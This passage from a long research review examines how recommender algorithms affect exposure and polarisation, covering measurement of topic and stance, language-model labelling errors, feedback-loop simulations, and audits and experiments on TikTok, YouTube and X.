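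A researcher can therefore make polarisation disappear by dividing topics finely enough. The whole gap lies within topics if all posts share one, and between topics if every post has its own. Demszky et al. used 8 topics, Gentzkow et al. 22 and Hosseinmardi et al. 24. He et al. tried between 10 and 50 topics, chose 39 because that number gave the most coherent sets of keywords, and removed nine topics that had little to do with ideology, such as recipes and sport.

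The boundary between a subtopic and a framing is often unclear. On immigration, MSNBC might report on overcrowded camps for asylum seekers while Fox News reports on crime at the border. These could be two subjects or two ways of looking at one subject. Hosseinmardi and colleagues don't try to separate subtopic from framing, and their language score includes both.

*Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026) gets further by classifying the kind of event each headline reports, so that one immigration headline may count as policy and another as crime. Sobhy then gave each of 25 French outlets two scores, one for how unusual its choice of events was and one for how unusual its use of loaded or threatening wording was. Across 902,111 headlines from 2022 to 2025, the two scores correlated at about 0.74. Outlets that were unusual in one respect tended to be unusual in the other, but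 nearly half of the variation in each score was not explained by the other.

The best topics for measuring disagreement are those that both sides could plausibly write about. "The driving charge" is one, but "damage to shops from the driving charge" builds one side's argument into the topic. A result is more convincing if it holds for both a broad and a narrow definition of the topic, and if the researcher chose both definitions before looking at the groups.

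### Errors in stance labels

A video's topic label doesn't show its stance. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) report that "#trump" and "#donaldtrump" were among the six hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels used most on American TikTok in 2024. They therefore asked three language models to classify each political video as for or against one of the parties, or neutral, and took the majority answer. They left out the roughly 11% of videos for which no answer had a majority.

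How well language models identify topic and stance depends on the material. The best published figures come from *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly for 95% to 98% of test videos, and the stance for 90% on vaccines, 94% on US politics, 98% on climate change and 100% on the flat-earth theory. But each topic had only 50 test videos, so the true accuracy on vaccines could easily be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The researchers also collected the videos through searches such as "proof earth is flat", which probably favoured clear-cut cases.

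Other papers report lower scores. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a model judged the stance of other models' replies to politicians' posts. It labelled 31 of 35 direct replies correctly, and 28 of 35 replies that quoted the post. The best model in *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of Bluesky users' stances on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, was 81% accurate. It scored 66% for Trump and 73% for Harris on a measure that weights rare and common stances equally. For war reporting, *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 between two people and about 0.6 between a model and each of them.

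Even an accuracy of 90% does more damage than it seems to. Suppose the two groups see completely opposite stances, so that $I(G;S \mid T)$ is 1 bit, and the model mislabels posts at random:

| Accuracy of stance labels | Measured $I(G;S \mid T)$ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |

Random labelling errors make groups look less polarised than they are, but a researcher who knows the error rate can correct for them. If the model mislabels a share *e* of the "for" posts and the same share of the "against" posts, and labels a share *s* of all posts "for", the true share is (*s* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). For example, if the error rate is 10% and the model labels 90% of posts "for", the true share is 100%.

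Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they can make the groups look polarised when they are not. Suppose both groups see an even mix, but the model misreads a fifth of the opposing posts in the centre's feeds as supportive and a fifth of the supportive posts in the suburbs' feeds as opposed. The centre's posts now appear to be 60% in favour and the suburbs' 40%. An observer using these labels would score 0.52 on the partisanship measure, as in the example with the two names for a tax.

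Giving a model information about who wrote a post can improve its accuracy but makes this kind of error more likely. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a summary of each user's past posts on a political forum, including the user's ideological leaning. Accuracy rose by between 17.5% and 38.5%, to as much as 74%. Such summaries are useful for interpreting sarcasm, but a model told that a user is conservative may label an ambiguous post as conservative for that reason alone. A study that then compares the stances of liberals and conservatives will partly measure the information it gave the model.

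Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Sobhy took a majority vote of three models and warns that they may share mistakes because their training data overlap. Two people labelled a sample of 499 headlines without seeing the models' answers. The models had found 86% of the headlines that these people considered threatening, but the people agreed with only 42% of the models' labels for threatening language. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) reports that its stance classifier introduces a mild bias into its comparison of pro-Israel and pro-Palestine messages, though the bias is small compared with the differences it found.

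### When the choice of topic is political

Differences in topic, which $I(G;T)$ measures, can also be harmful. During Joe Biden's presidency, Fox News gave immigration about three times as much airtime as the next channel, according to an earlier version of the television study, *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (2023). MSNBC gave far more airtime than the others to abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Each channel favoured an issue that tends to help the party its viewers support. Two viewers could hear neutral reports and still come away with different ideas of what the country's main problem is.

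The chain rule can separate this from ordinary differences in taste. Let *C* record whether a post is about public affairs at all. Then

$$I(G;T) = I(G;C) + I(G;T \mid C)$$

The difference between groups counts towards $I(G;C)$ if the centre reads about politics and the suburbs read about cooking, and towards $I(G;T \mid C)$ if both read about politics but the centre follows housing and the suburbs follow crime. The second kind of difference deserves a closer look, especially if a party campaigns on those issues or one group hardly hears about something that affects it. A difference between cooking and football is rarely as concerning, although a group that sees no political news is also missing something.

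A recommender can also show users less of a divisive topic while mostly showing them their own side of it. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 automated TikTok accounts, most of which had an interest in both a divisive topic and cooking. For subjects such as vaccines and climate change, the recommendations leaned strongly towards cooking, which would look reassuring in an audit of topics alone. But the videos that TikTok did recommend on divisive topics generally matched the account's own stance.

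### Auditing a feed

An audit that keeps topic and stance apart could run as follows:

1. Define the groups from information outside the feed, such as a survey. If the researcher infers people's politics from the posts they see, the groups will differ in what they see by construction.
2. Fix the topics in advance at two levels of detail, and report how many posts fit none of them. Demszky and colleagues had to drop between 11% and 26% of tweets per shooting because their topic was unclear.
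3. Label each post's stance without telling the labeller, whether a person or a model, which group saw it. Allow "neutral" and "unclear" as answers. Then have people check a random sample from every combination of group and topic, and correct the shares if the error rates differ.
4. Report how much the groups' topics overlap. Where one group has hardly any posts on a topic, leave the comparison of stances blank instead of entering zero.
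5. Calculate $I(G;T)$ and $I(G;S \mid T)$ with equal weight for each person. Shuffle the group labels between people many times, keeping each person's posts together, and compare the results with the shuffled averages.
6. Repeat the calculation on the posts that the system could have shown each person. This matters for topics as well as stances. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), language models chose which posts to recommend from a fixed pool, and they picked more posts on news and social concerns than the pool's mix would suggest when the prompt was neutral, but fewer when it asked for popular posts. If the gap between the groups is already as large in the available posts as in the feed, the ranking didn't widen it.

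## How narrowing builds up over rounds of recommendation

An audit of a feed captures one moment, but a platform's ranking model keeps learning from how users respond to its recommendations. A small skew in this month's recommendations can therefore enter the data used to produce next month's. Outsiders can rarely follow this process on a real platform for long, so most research on it relies on simulations.

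### One turn of the loop

Nearly all of these simulations repeat the same cycle:

1. The recommender estimates how much each user will like each item and shows every user a ranked list.
2. Each user picks something, guided partly by taste and partly by its position on the list.
3. The simulation adds these choices to the training data.
4. The recommender retrains on the enlarged data, and its new estimates determine the next lists.

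Suppose 100 people a day choose between two equally good articles about the driving charge. On the first day, 51 happen to pick article A and 49 pick article B. From then on, a recommender puts the article with more clicks on top, and 60 of the 100 people click the top article each day. After ten days, A has 591 clicks and B has 409. Someone looking at the click data could conclude that many people prefer A, even though nobody does.

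Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding. Their paper is the origin of the claim that the loop itself makes users more alike than their tastes warrant. They simulated 100 users over 100 rounds, with ten new items arriving in each round. Every user has a fixed true liking for each item and a slightly inaccurate idea of it in advance, $P_{ui}$. In each round, user *u* takes the one item with the highest value of

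$$\text{rank}(i)^{-0.8}\,P_{ui}$$

The top item on the list therefore gets about six times the weight of the tenth. Nobody takes the same item twice.

The researchers compared four working recommenders with two reference recommenders. Each working recommender used one of the following: overall popularity, item attributes (content filtering), the choices of a user's social contacts (social filtering), or patterns learned from everyone's past choices (matrix factorisation). One reference recommender ordered items at random, and the other, the "ideal" recommender, ordered them by how much each user truly liked them.

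### A measure that depends on who is paired with whom

To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the Jaccard index of the two sets of items they had taken:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|D_u \cap D_v|}{|D_u \cup D_v|}$$

If Ana and Ben have each watched ten films and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then subtracted the index that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender. That index is a sensible baseline because people with similar tastes should watch some of the same films even when every recommendation is perfect.

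When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained every round, overlap rose above the ideal level for all four working recommenders and kept growing. Excess overlap was generally higher for users who got less enjoyment than the ideal recommender would have given them, so the added similarity was not a sign of better recommendations.

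The recommenders that trained once and those that trained repeatedly also differed in other ways. Those that trained once learned from 50 rounds of data and then ran for 50 rounds, while the others started after only ten rounds and ran for 90. The repeatedly trained recommenders could also recommend newer items, not just those from the first 50 rounds. Some of the difference in results may therefore have nothing to do with how many times the feedback loop repeated.

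In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) found a larger problem when they tried to replicate the result. Chaney and colleagues had matched users by the tastes that each recommender had learned, which change whenever it retrains. The replication team at first assumed that users were matched by their true tastes, which stay fixed. The two versions differ by one line among hundreds of lines of code. Across 400 trials, matching by true tastes reversed the conclusion for two of the four recommenders. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did. *T-RECS* (2021), a software paper by the same group, used the original matching and got results similar to those of Chaney and colleagues.

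A small example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben have the same taste in films, and so do Cara and Dan. The ideal recommender leads Ana and Ben to films 1 and 2, and Cara and Dan to films 3 and 4. A real recommender gets the groups wrong and leads Ana and Cara to films 1 and 3, and Ben and Dan to films 2 and 4.

| Users compared | Overlap, real recommender | Overlap, ideal recommender | Difference |
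|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by learned tastes (Ana–Cara, Ben–Dan) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Matched by true tastes (Ana–Ben, Cara–Dan) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Matching by learned tastes selects people who get similar lists from the real recommender, so it tends to find excess overlap. Matching by true tastes tends to find too little, because it selects people who would get similar lists from the ideal recommender. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable, but neither shows whether the population as a whole has become more alike, which it hasn't in the example.

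Chaney and colleagues also compared random pairs of users, which avoids both problems. All four working recommenders produced more overlap than the ideal one, with the popularity recommender producing the most and content filtering the least. This result is better evidence for homogenisation than the more famous one, although random pairs can't show whether small groups of similar users are becoming more alike.

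### The diversity paradox

Simulations can reproduce the diversity paradox from Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment, in which individual variety holds steady or rises while collective variety falls. Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation by Aridor and colleagues in which recommendations kept each user's consumption from narrowing but made users' consumption overlap more. This paradox helps explain why papers on "filter bubbles" seem to contradict each other, since a paper that reported only the first result would appear to conflict with one that reported only the second.

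In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) separated the two with a simple model. Each item has a quality and a genre, represented as a position on a line. Each of 1,000 users has a favourite position and consumes one item in each of 100 rounds. Within-person diversity is the average variance of the genres that one user consumes, and between-person difference is the variance of the users' average genres. The variance of genres in everyone's pooled consumption is the sum of these two measures, just as the entropies add up for viewpoints.

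Recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced the differences between users but hardly changed average within-person diversity. Most users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there collected the most clicks and the recommenders promoted them further. This drew users with unusual tastes towards the middle and widened their range, but narrowed the range of users with mainstream tastes. These changes in range roughly cancelled out in the average.

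Anwar and colleagues define the strength of a filter bubble as between-person difference divided by within-person diversity. By that definition, these recommenders weakened filter bubbles, but they did so by moving everyone towards the same blockbusters, which someone worried about niche tastes would not call an improvement.

### Comparing end states, or following people over time

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, based their simulation on real purchase records instead of invented tastes. The data covered 2,191 Amazon customers and 1,561 product categories. Starting from six months of real purchases, they simulated 24 months and retrained the recommender every month. On each simulated day, the same customers shopped as on that day in the real data, and they bought the same number of items.

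The most important setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a given purchase comes from the recommender's list of 20 suggestions. For other purchases, customers choose from items they already know (40% generally popular, 40% from their past purchases) and a random selection of unfamiliar ones (20%).

After 24 months, each customer's purchases were more even the higher the adoption rate, as measured by a lower Gini coefficient. The fall in the coefficient ranged from about 11% with LightGCN, a recommender based on the network of customers and products, to 35% with NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation. Collective diversity fell with most recommenders, by up to 28%, which is another instance of the diversity paradox. But the average overlap between customers rose by 110% with LightGCN and fell by 33% with NeuMF, so whether the loop makes people more alike depends on the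 algorithm. LightGCN suggested only the 20 most popular categories.

In their 2026 revision, Barlacchi and colleagues used a smaller Amazon sample (1,021 customers), added 366 listeners and 9,254 artists from the music service Last.fm, and tested eight recommenders. Comparing end states again showed gains in individual diversity, which were sharp on Last.fm and mild for most recommenders on Amazon. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed the simulations month by month, individual diversity fell over time at every rate. They conclude that the end-state gains are "illusory".

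These invented Gini coefficients follow the pattern they describe:

| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

At every adoption rate, consumption becomes less even as the months pass. In the month 24 column, heavier use of the recommender goes with a lower Gini coefficient, but this does not mean that people's consumption broadens as they use it.

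The rows can also be misleading, because individual diversity falls even in the study's simulations with an adoption rate of zero, where nobody ever takes a recommendation. The recommender therefore can't be the cause of the whole decline. One likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, since 80% of the items offered under it are either generally popular or already familiar to the customer.

The measure itself may also contribute to the rise in the Gini coefficient. The researchers calculate the coefficient from a person's consumption history, counting only items the person has consumed. If the history accumulates from month to month, as their definition implies, the coefficient can rise while tastes stay the same. For example, someone might always have an 80% chance of buying coffee and a 20% chance of buying tea. After two purchases, the coefficient is 0, because the person has bought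 either one product twice or each product once. After hundreds of purchases, it will be about 0.3.

Comparing the rows with each other is a better way to find out what the recommender did. In the invented table, the recommender lowers the Gini coefficient by up to 0.10 at every point and has no effect on the trend. "Illusory" is therefore too strong a word for the gain, though the gain may matter little. With one recommender on Last.fm, SpectralCF, listeners spread their plays more evenly over artists they already listened to and discovered hardly anything new.

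The evidence for the collective effects is stronger. On Amazon, the collective Gini coefficient with SpectralCF was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. On average across the recommenders, concentration also rose faster at first when adoption was higher, and customers' purchases overlapped more. Both effects were much weaker on Last.fm, where the catalogue is larger and listeners have less in common to begin with.

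### Recommenders that generate, and users that are language models

Most of the recommenders in these studies score every item and list the highest-scoring ones. A generative recommender represents each item as a short sequence of codes, often with broad distinctions first and finer ones later, and recommends an item by generating its codes one at a time, much as a language model generates text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two that score items, SASRec and Mamba4Rec.

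They also replaced the usual formula for user choice with a language model, Qwen3-8B. For each simulated shopper, the model received a profile written from a real customer's purchase history, a record of recent choices and a list of five products, then picked one product and gave a reason. Every five rounds, it revised the profile based on the shopper's choices. The simulation ran for 15 rounds, with retraining after each, on Amazon data for office products (4,905 users) and toys and games (19,412 users).

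The variety of product categories on users' lists fell in most cases, and it fell fastest at the start with the two recommenders that score items. The other results after 15 rounds are more mixed:

| Recommender | Type | Overlap of lists, office products | Overlap of lists, toys | Gini of exposure, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores items | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Scores items | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.760 |
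| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.916 |

Overlap here is the average Jaccard index between two users' lists. Random lists of five office products would score about 0.001, so all four recommenders gave users lists that were far more alike than random ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four recommenders, and the two generative recommenders ended with the most concentrated exposure.

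TIGER's low overlap is compatible with its very high Gini coefficient. If a recommender spread its lists evenly over 358 of the 11,924 toys, 97% of the catalogue would never appear and the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, yet the average overlap between two users' lists would be below 0.01.

The codes also show where a generative recommender's output narrows. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The later codes stayed more varied, so users still received different products, but from a shrinking set of broad groups.

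Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is hard to tell real differences between recommenders from chance. Their simulated shoppers also had to pick one of the five products on the list, so the adoption rate, in Barlacchi and colleagues' terms, was always 1. A real shopper could ignore the list and search for something else, which would weaken the feedback loop.

Yang and colleagues did not check whether their language-model shoppers choose as real shoppers would. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identifies one way such simulations go wrong. A trait describing how active a user is also affects what the simulated user prefers, though designers usually assume it affects only how long that user browses. A simulated population of heavy users could then differ in taste from a population of light users only because of the wording of the prompt.

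The best safeguard is to compare simulated users with real outcomes. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses 55 past experiments on food recommendations to check whether simulated users respond to different versions of a recommender as real customers did. Success with food recommendations would still be little evidence that simulated users respond realistically to political content. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), in which simulated users browse real Twitter posts, treats its results as a way to choose which ideas to test on people.

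### What a simulation can establish

Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two uses of simulation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to find out what a proposed dam would do, and calibrated its water flows with measurements from the bay. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation had almost nothing in common with a real city, but it showed that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

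Most simulations of recommenders are closer to Schelling's model. They can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce narrowing, and they let researchers change one part of the loop while holding the rest fixed. Researchers can't use them to estimate how much narrowing happens on Amazon or YouTube, because the simulated amount depends on quantities they choose, such as the adoption rate. That estimate requires experiments on real users.

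Proofs about these models have the same limit. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) proves that echo chambers will "inevitably occur" in a model where approving of an item always moves a user's recorded taste towards the item's category, and later recommendations follow that recorded taste. The proof doesn't show whether people behave this way.

Their "echo chamber" is also a fall in the number and evenness of product categories on a user's list, measured with data from the review sites Ciao and Epinions. The simulated users hold opinions only about products, and the same is true of users in the Amazon and Last.fm studies. A shift in a customer's purchases from electrical outlets to coffee, for example, does not reduce their contact with opposing views.

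The measures don't transfer easily to viewpoints either. The Jaccard index counts only identical items, so if two people each read ten posts making the same argument for the driving charge, but have no posts in common, their overlap is zero. *T-RECS* gives a related example, in which two users each stay loyal to a different creator while the creators' work gradually becomes more alike. The index stays the same even though the users are consuming increasingly similar work.

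Chaney and colleagues' baseline can itself contain echo chambers, because it is an ideal recommender that gives people what they will like most. If supporters of the charge most enjoy posts that agree with them, the ideal recommender puts them in an echo chamber, and a real recommender that does the same has an excess homogenisation of zero.

Simulations of viewpoints therefore have to represent opinions directly, as the model by Zhao and colleagues does. When the simulated platform recommends posts with opinions similar to the user's, like-minded neighbourhoods tend to form before opinions divide, but opinions more typically divide first if it recommends posts by people who share contacts with the user. The result depends on the model's formula for how opinions change.

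Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, replaced that kind of formula with language models that could post, repost and follow one another on a minimal platform. Partisan echo chambers formed too. The researchers tried six remedies, including chronological feeds and algorithms designed to bridge divides. These brought modest improvements at best and in some cases made outcomes worse. However, the language models learned how partisans behave online partly from text written on existing platforms, so their behaviour may already reflect the effects of the algorithms that such a simulation is meant to test.

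## What the algorithm adds to people's own choices

To find out what a recommender does to the people who use it, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different ranking. Let $Y_i(A)$ be some measure of person *i*'s exposure or opinions under ranking *A*, and $Y_i(B)$ the same measure under ranking *B*. The effect of *A* relative to *B* is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)$$

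Nobody can experience the same month under both rankings, so one of each person's two values is always missing. A randomised experiment instead assigns some people to *A* and others to *B*, then compares the groups' averages.

The meaning of "the effect of the algorithm" is clear only when the alternative is named. A researcher could compare X's ranked feed with a chronological feed, with a ranked feed that hides insults, or with no X at all, and each comparison could give a different result.

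### Why viewing logs can't settle the question

Ana has watched ten videos about the driving charge, and eight of them supported it. Her viewing log is the same in each of these cases:

| Supportive videos she would have watched without recommendations | What the recommender did |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | Made her viewing more one-sided |
| 8 of 10 | Left the balance unchanged |
| 10 of 10 | Made her viewing more balanced |

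Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate how much a recommender adds to people's own choices. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes shoppers who visit Amazon for winter gloves, notice a hat among the recommendations and click on it. A simple count attributes all of these clicks to the recommender, but some of the shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts attributed roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommendations, which is probably an overestimate, according to the paper.

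A log of what Ana watched also leaves out the recommendations she ignored. A platform could offer her extreme videos all day, and if she watched none of them, the log would not show it.

### Scripted accounts

Researchers can record what a platform offers by running automated accounts, often called sock puppets, that follow a fixed script. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 successful runs with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts with a party leaning spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever the For You feed served.

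Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which were about 23% of the unique videos recommended.

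Because the researchers chose each account's viewing history, the experiment is good evidence that the history changed the recommendations, but much weaker evidence about why the results differed between the two parties' accounts. The skew was larger than the researchers' models predicted from likes, comments, views and follower counts, but the researchers could not tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it.

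Partisan accounts also received more content from their own side as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, so the October accounts were different from the May ones, and the available videos had changed too. The increase therefore doesn't show that any one account's feed became more one-sided over time.

Audits of YouTube disagree about whether its recommendations lean left or right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots in six political groups, from far left to far right. In an earlier audit, real people opened their own accounts and clicked on recommendations according to a rule. That audit found a centre-right lean for all users, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Neither approach shows what people would have watched if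 they had chosen for themselves.

### Bots that copy a real person first

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined scripted accounts with real viewing histories. They took 125 histories from a large American panel, of which 32 were mostly centrist and 93 included substantial far-right viewing. The experiment had two phases:

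1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed recommendations instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each additional far-right video in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty would widen it by about one standard deviation. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

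This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were more moderate than the choices of its most partisan viewers. It doesn't show what those viewers would have watched without a recommender. The control bot replayed videos that a real person had watched while YouTube's recommendations were on the screen, so its viewing already reflected both the person's tastes and the algorithm's influence.

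The partisan scores also mix topic with stance. Each video gets its channel's score, and a cooking channel would probably score near zero. If YouTube recommended more cooking videos to a far-right viewer, the average score of the recommendations would become more moderate even though the viewer had seen no opposing arguments.

A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a viewer changes habits. Bots first watched 30 videos from far-right viewers' histories, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Far-right recommendations had practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust, while the sidebar adjusted about as fast as before. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so the timing for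 a real person could differ.

### People choosing from slanted lists

Because bots have no opinions to change, Liu and colleagues studied people's opinions, using a site they built to resemble YouTube. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, the first about gun control and the other three about the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. The balanced system recommended two videos from the same side as the one just watched and two from the other side, while the slanted system recommended three from the same side and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from either side at random. People could skip a video after 30 seconds, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

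The slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. Opinions on the policy barely changed. Most effects on opinion were not statistically significant, and the two that were, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues had enough participants to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. They found no consistent effect on affective polarisation either.

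The slanted system created a fairly mild bubble, though, because its slant followed the last video watched, so one choice from the other side reversed it. Someone choosing at random would have a 75% chance of watching a video from the same side as the opening video at the first choice, then 63%, 56% and 53%. That averages 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system. Over four choices, the differences the researchers observed amount to between a quarter and a half of one video per person, so large changes of opinion would have been surprising.

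The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment to test the "rabbit hole" theory that recommenders lead people to increasingly extreme material. It gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Rising extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although moderates shifted modestly towards the side whose videos they watched.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence against large, immediate effects on these two issues. They can't rule out gradual change over months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The site also didn't personalise its recommendations to each viewer's history. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) did find, in a controlled experiment, that personalisation and a ranking that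 rewarded engagement together increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content, but it doesn't show how much either feature contributed.

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment on the real site. For a month, 2,142 frequent users had a browser extension installed. For two of those weeks, one group's extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a background tab, which changed the history that YouTube used to make recommendations.

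YouTube then recommended more news to these users, and they watched more of it. Their recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, and this change outlasted the intervention. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. Changing the recommendations changed what people watched, so their tastes can't fully explain their viewing. But the extra news had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their support for democratic norms.

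### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a platform's own algorithm can shift political opinions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, paid American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

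Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had it off, and of switching it off for people who had it on. In each case, they compared the people who switched with similar people who kept their old setting. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

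| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

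All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarisation. None of the effects of switching it off were significant at the 5% level.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for one person but noticeable across a population. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 20% of those who kept it considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33% among those who kept the chronological feed and 41% among those who switched.

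These results come from the 1,206 participants who started with the chronological feed, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the combined shift runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The estimate for switching the algorithm off comes from a much larger group and is precise enough to rule out an equal shift in the opposite direction.

Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. Liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%, but were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones. The mix of sources changed more, and a count of liberal and conservative posts alone would have missed most of that change. Posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%, while posts from political activists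 rose from 22% to 27%.

### Why switching off didn't undo the effect

The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among people who started with the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched also followed more activist accounts, and the whole increase came from conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

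Suppose Dan tries the algorithmic feed, discovers three activists there and follows them. When he returns to the chronological feed, he still sees their posts. An experiment that starts when he switches back would compare him with someone who kept the algorithm on. It could find no difference between their opinions, even though the algorithm had already changed both people's views.

Gauthier and colleagues also found evidence of this in the feeds. They compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had kept the chronological setting. The exact figure is less certain because this comparison uses the small group who ran a browser extension at the end.

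The explanation is plausible but not proven, because no group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who started with the chronological feed had also chosen it over X's default. They were older and better educated on average, and followed the news on X more. Reweighting the data to allow for such differences didn't change the result, but people who chose that feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

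In one of the experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones changed the political content that users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment tested only what happens when long-standing users lose the algorithm, so it is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence than many people took it to be. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching it on did.

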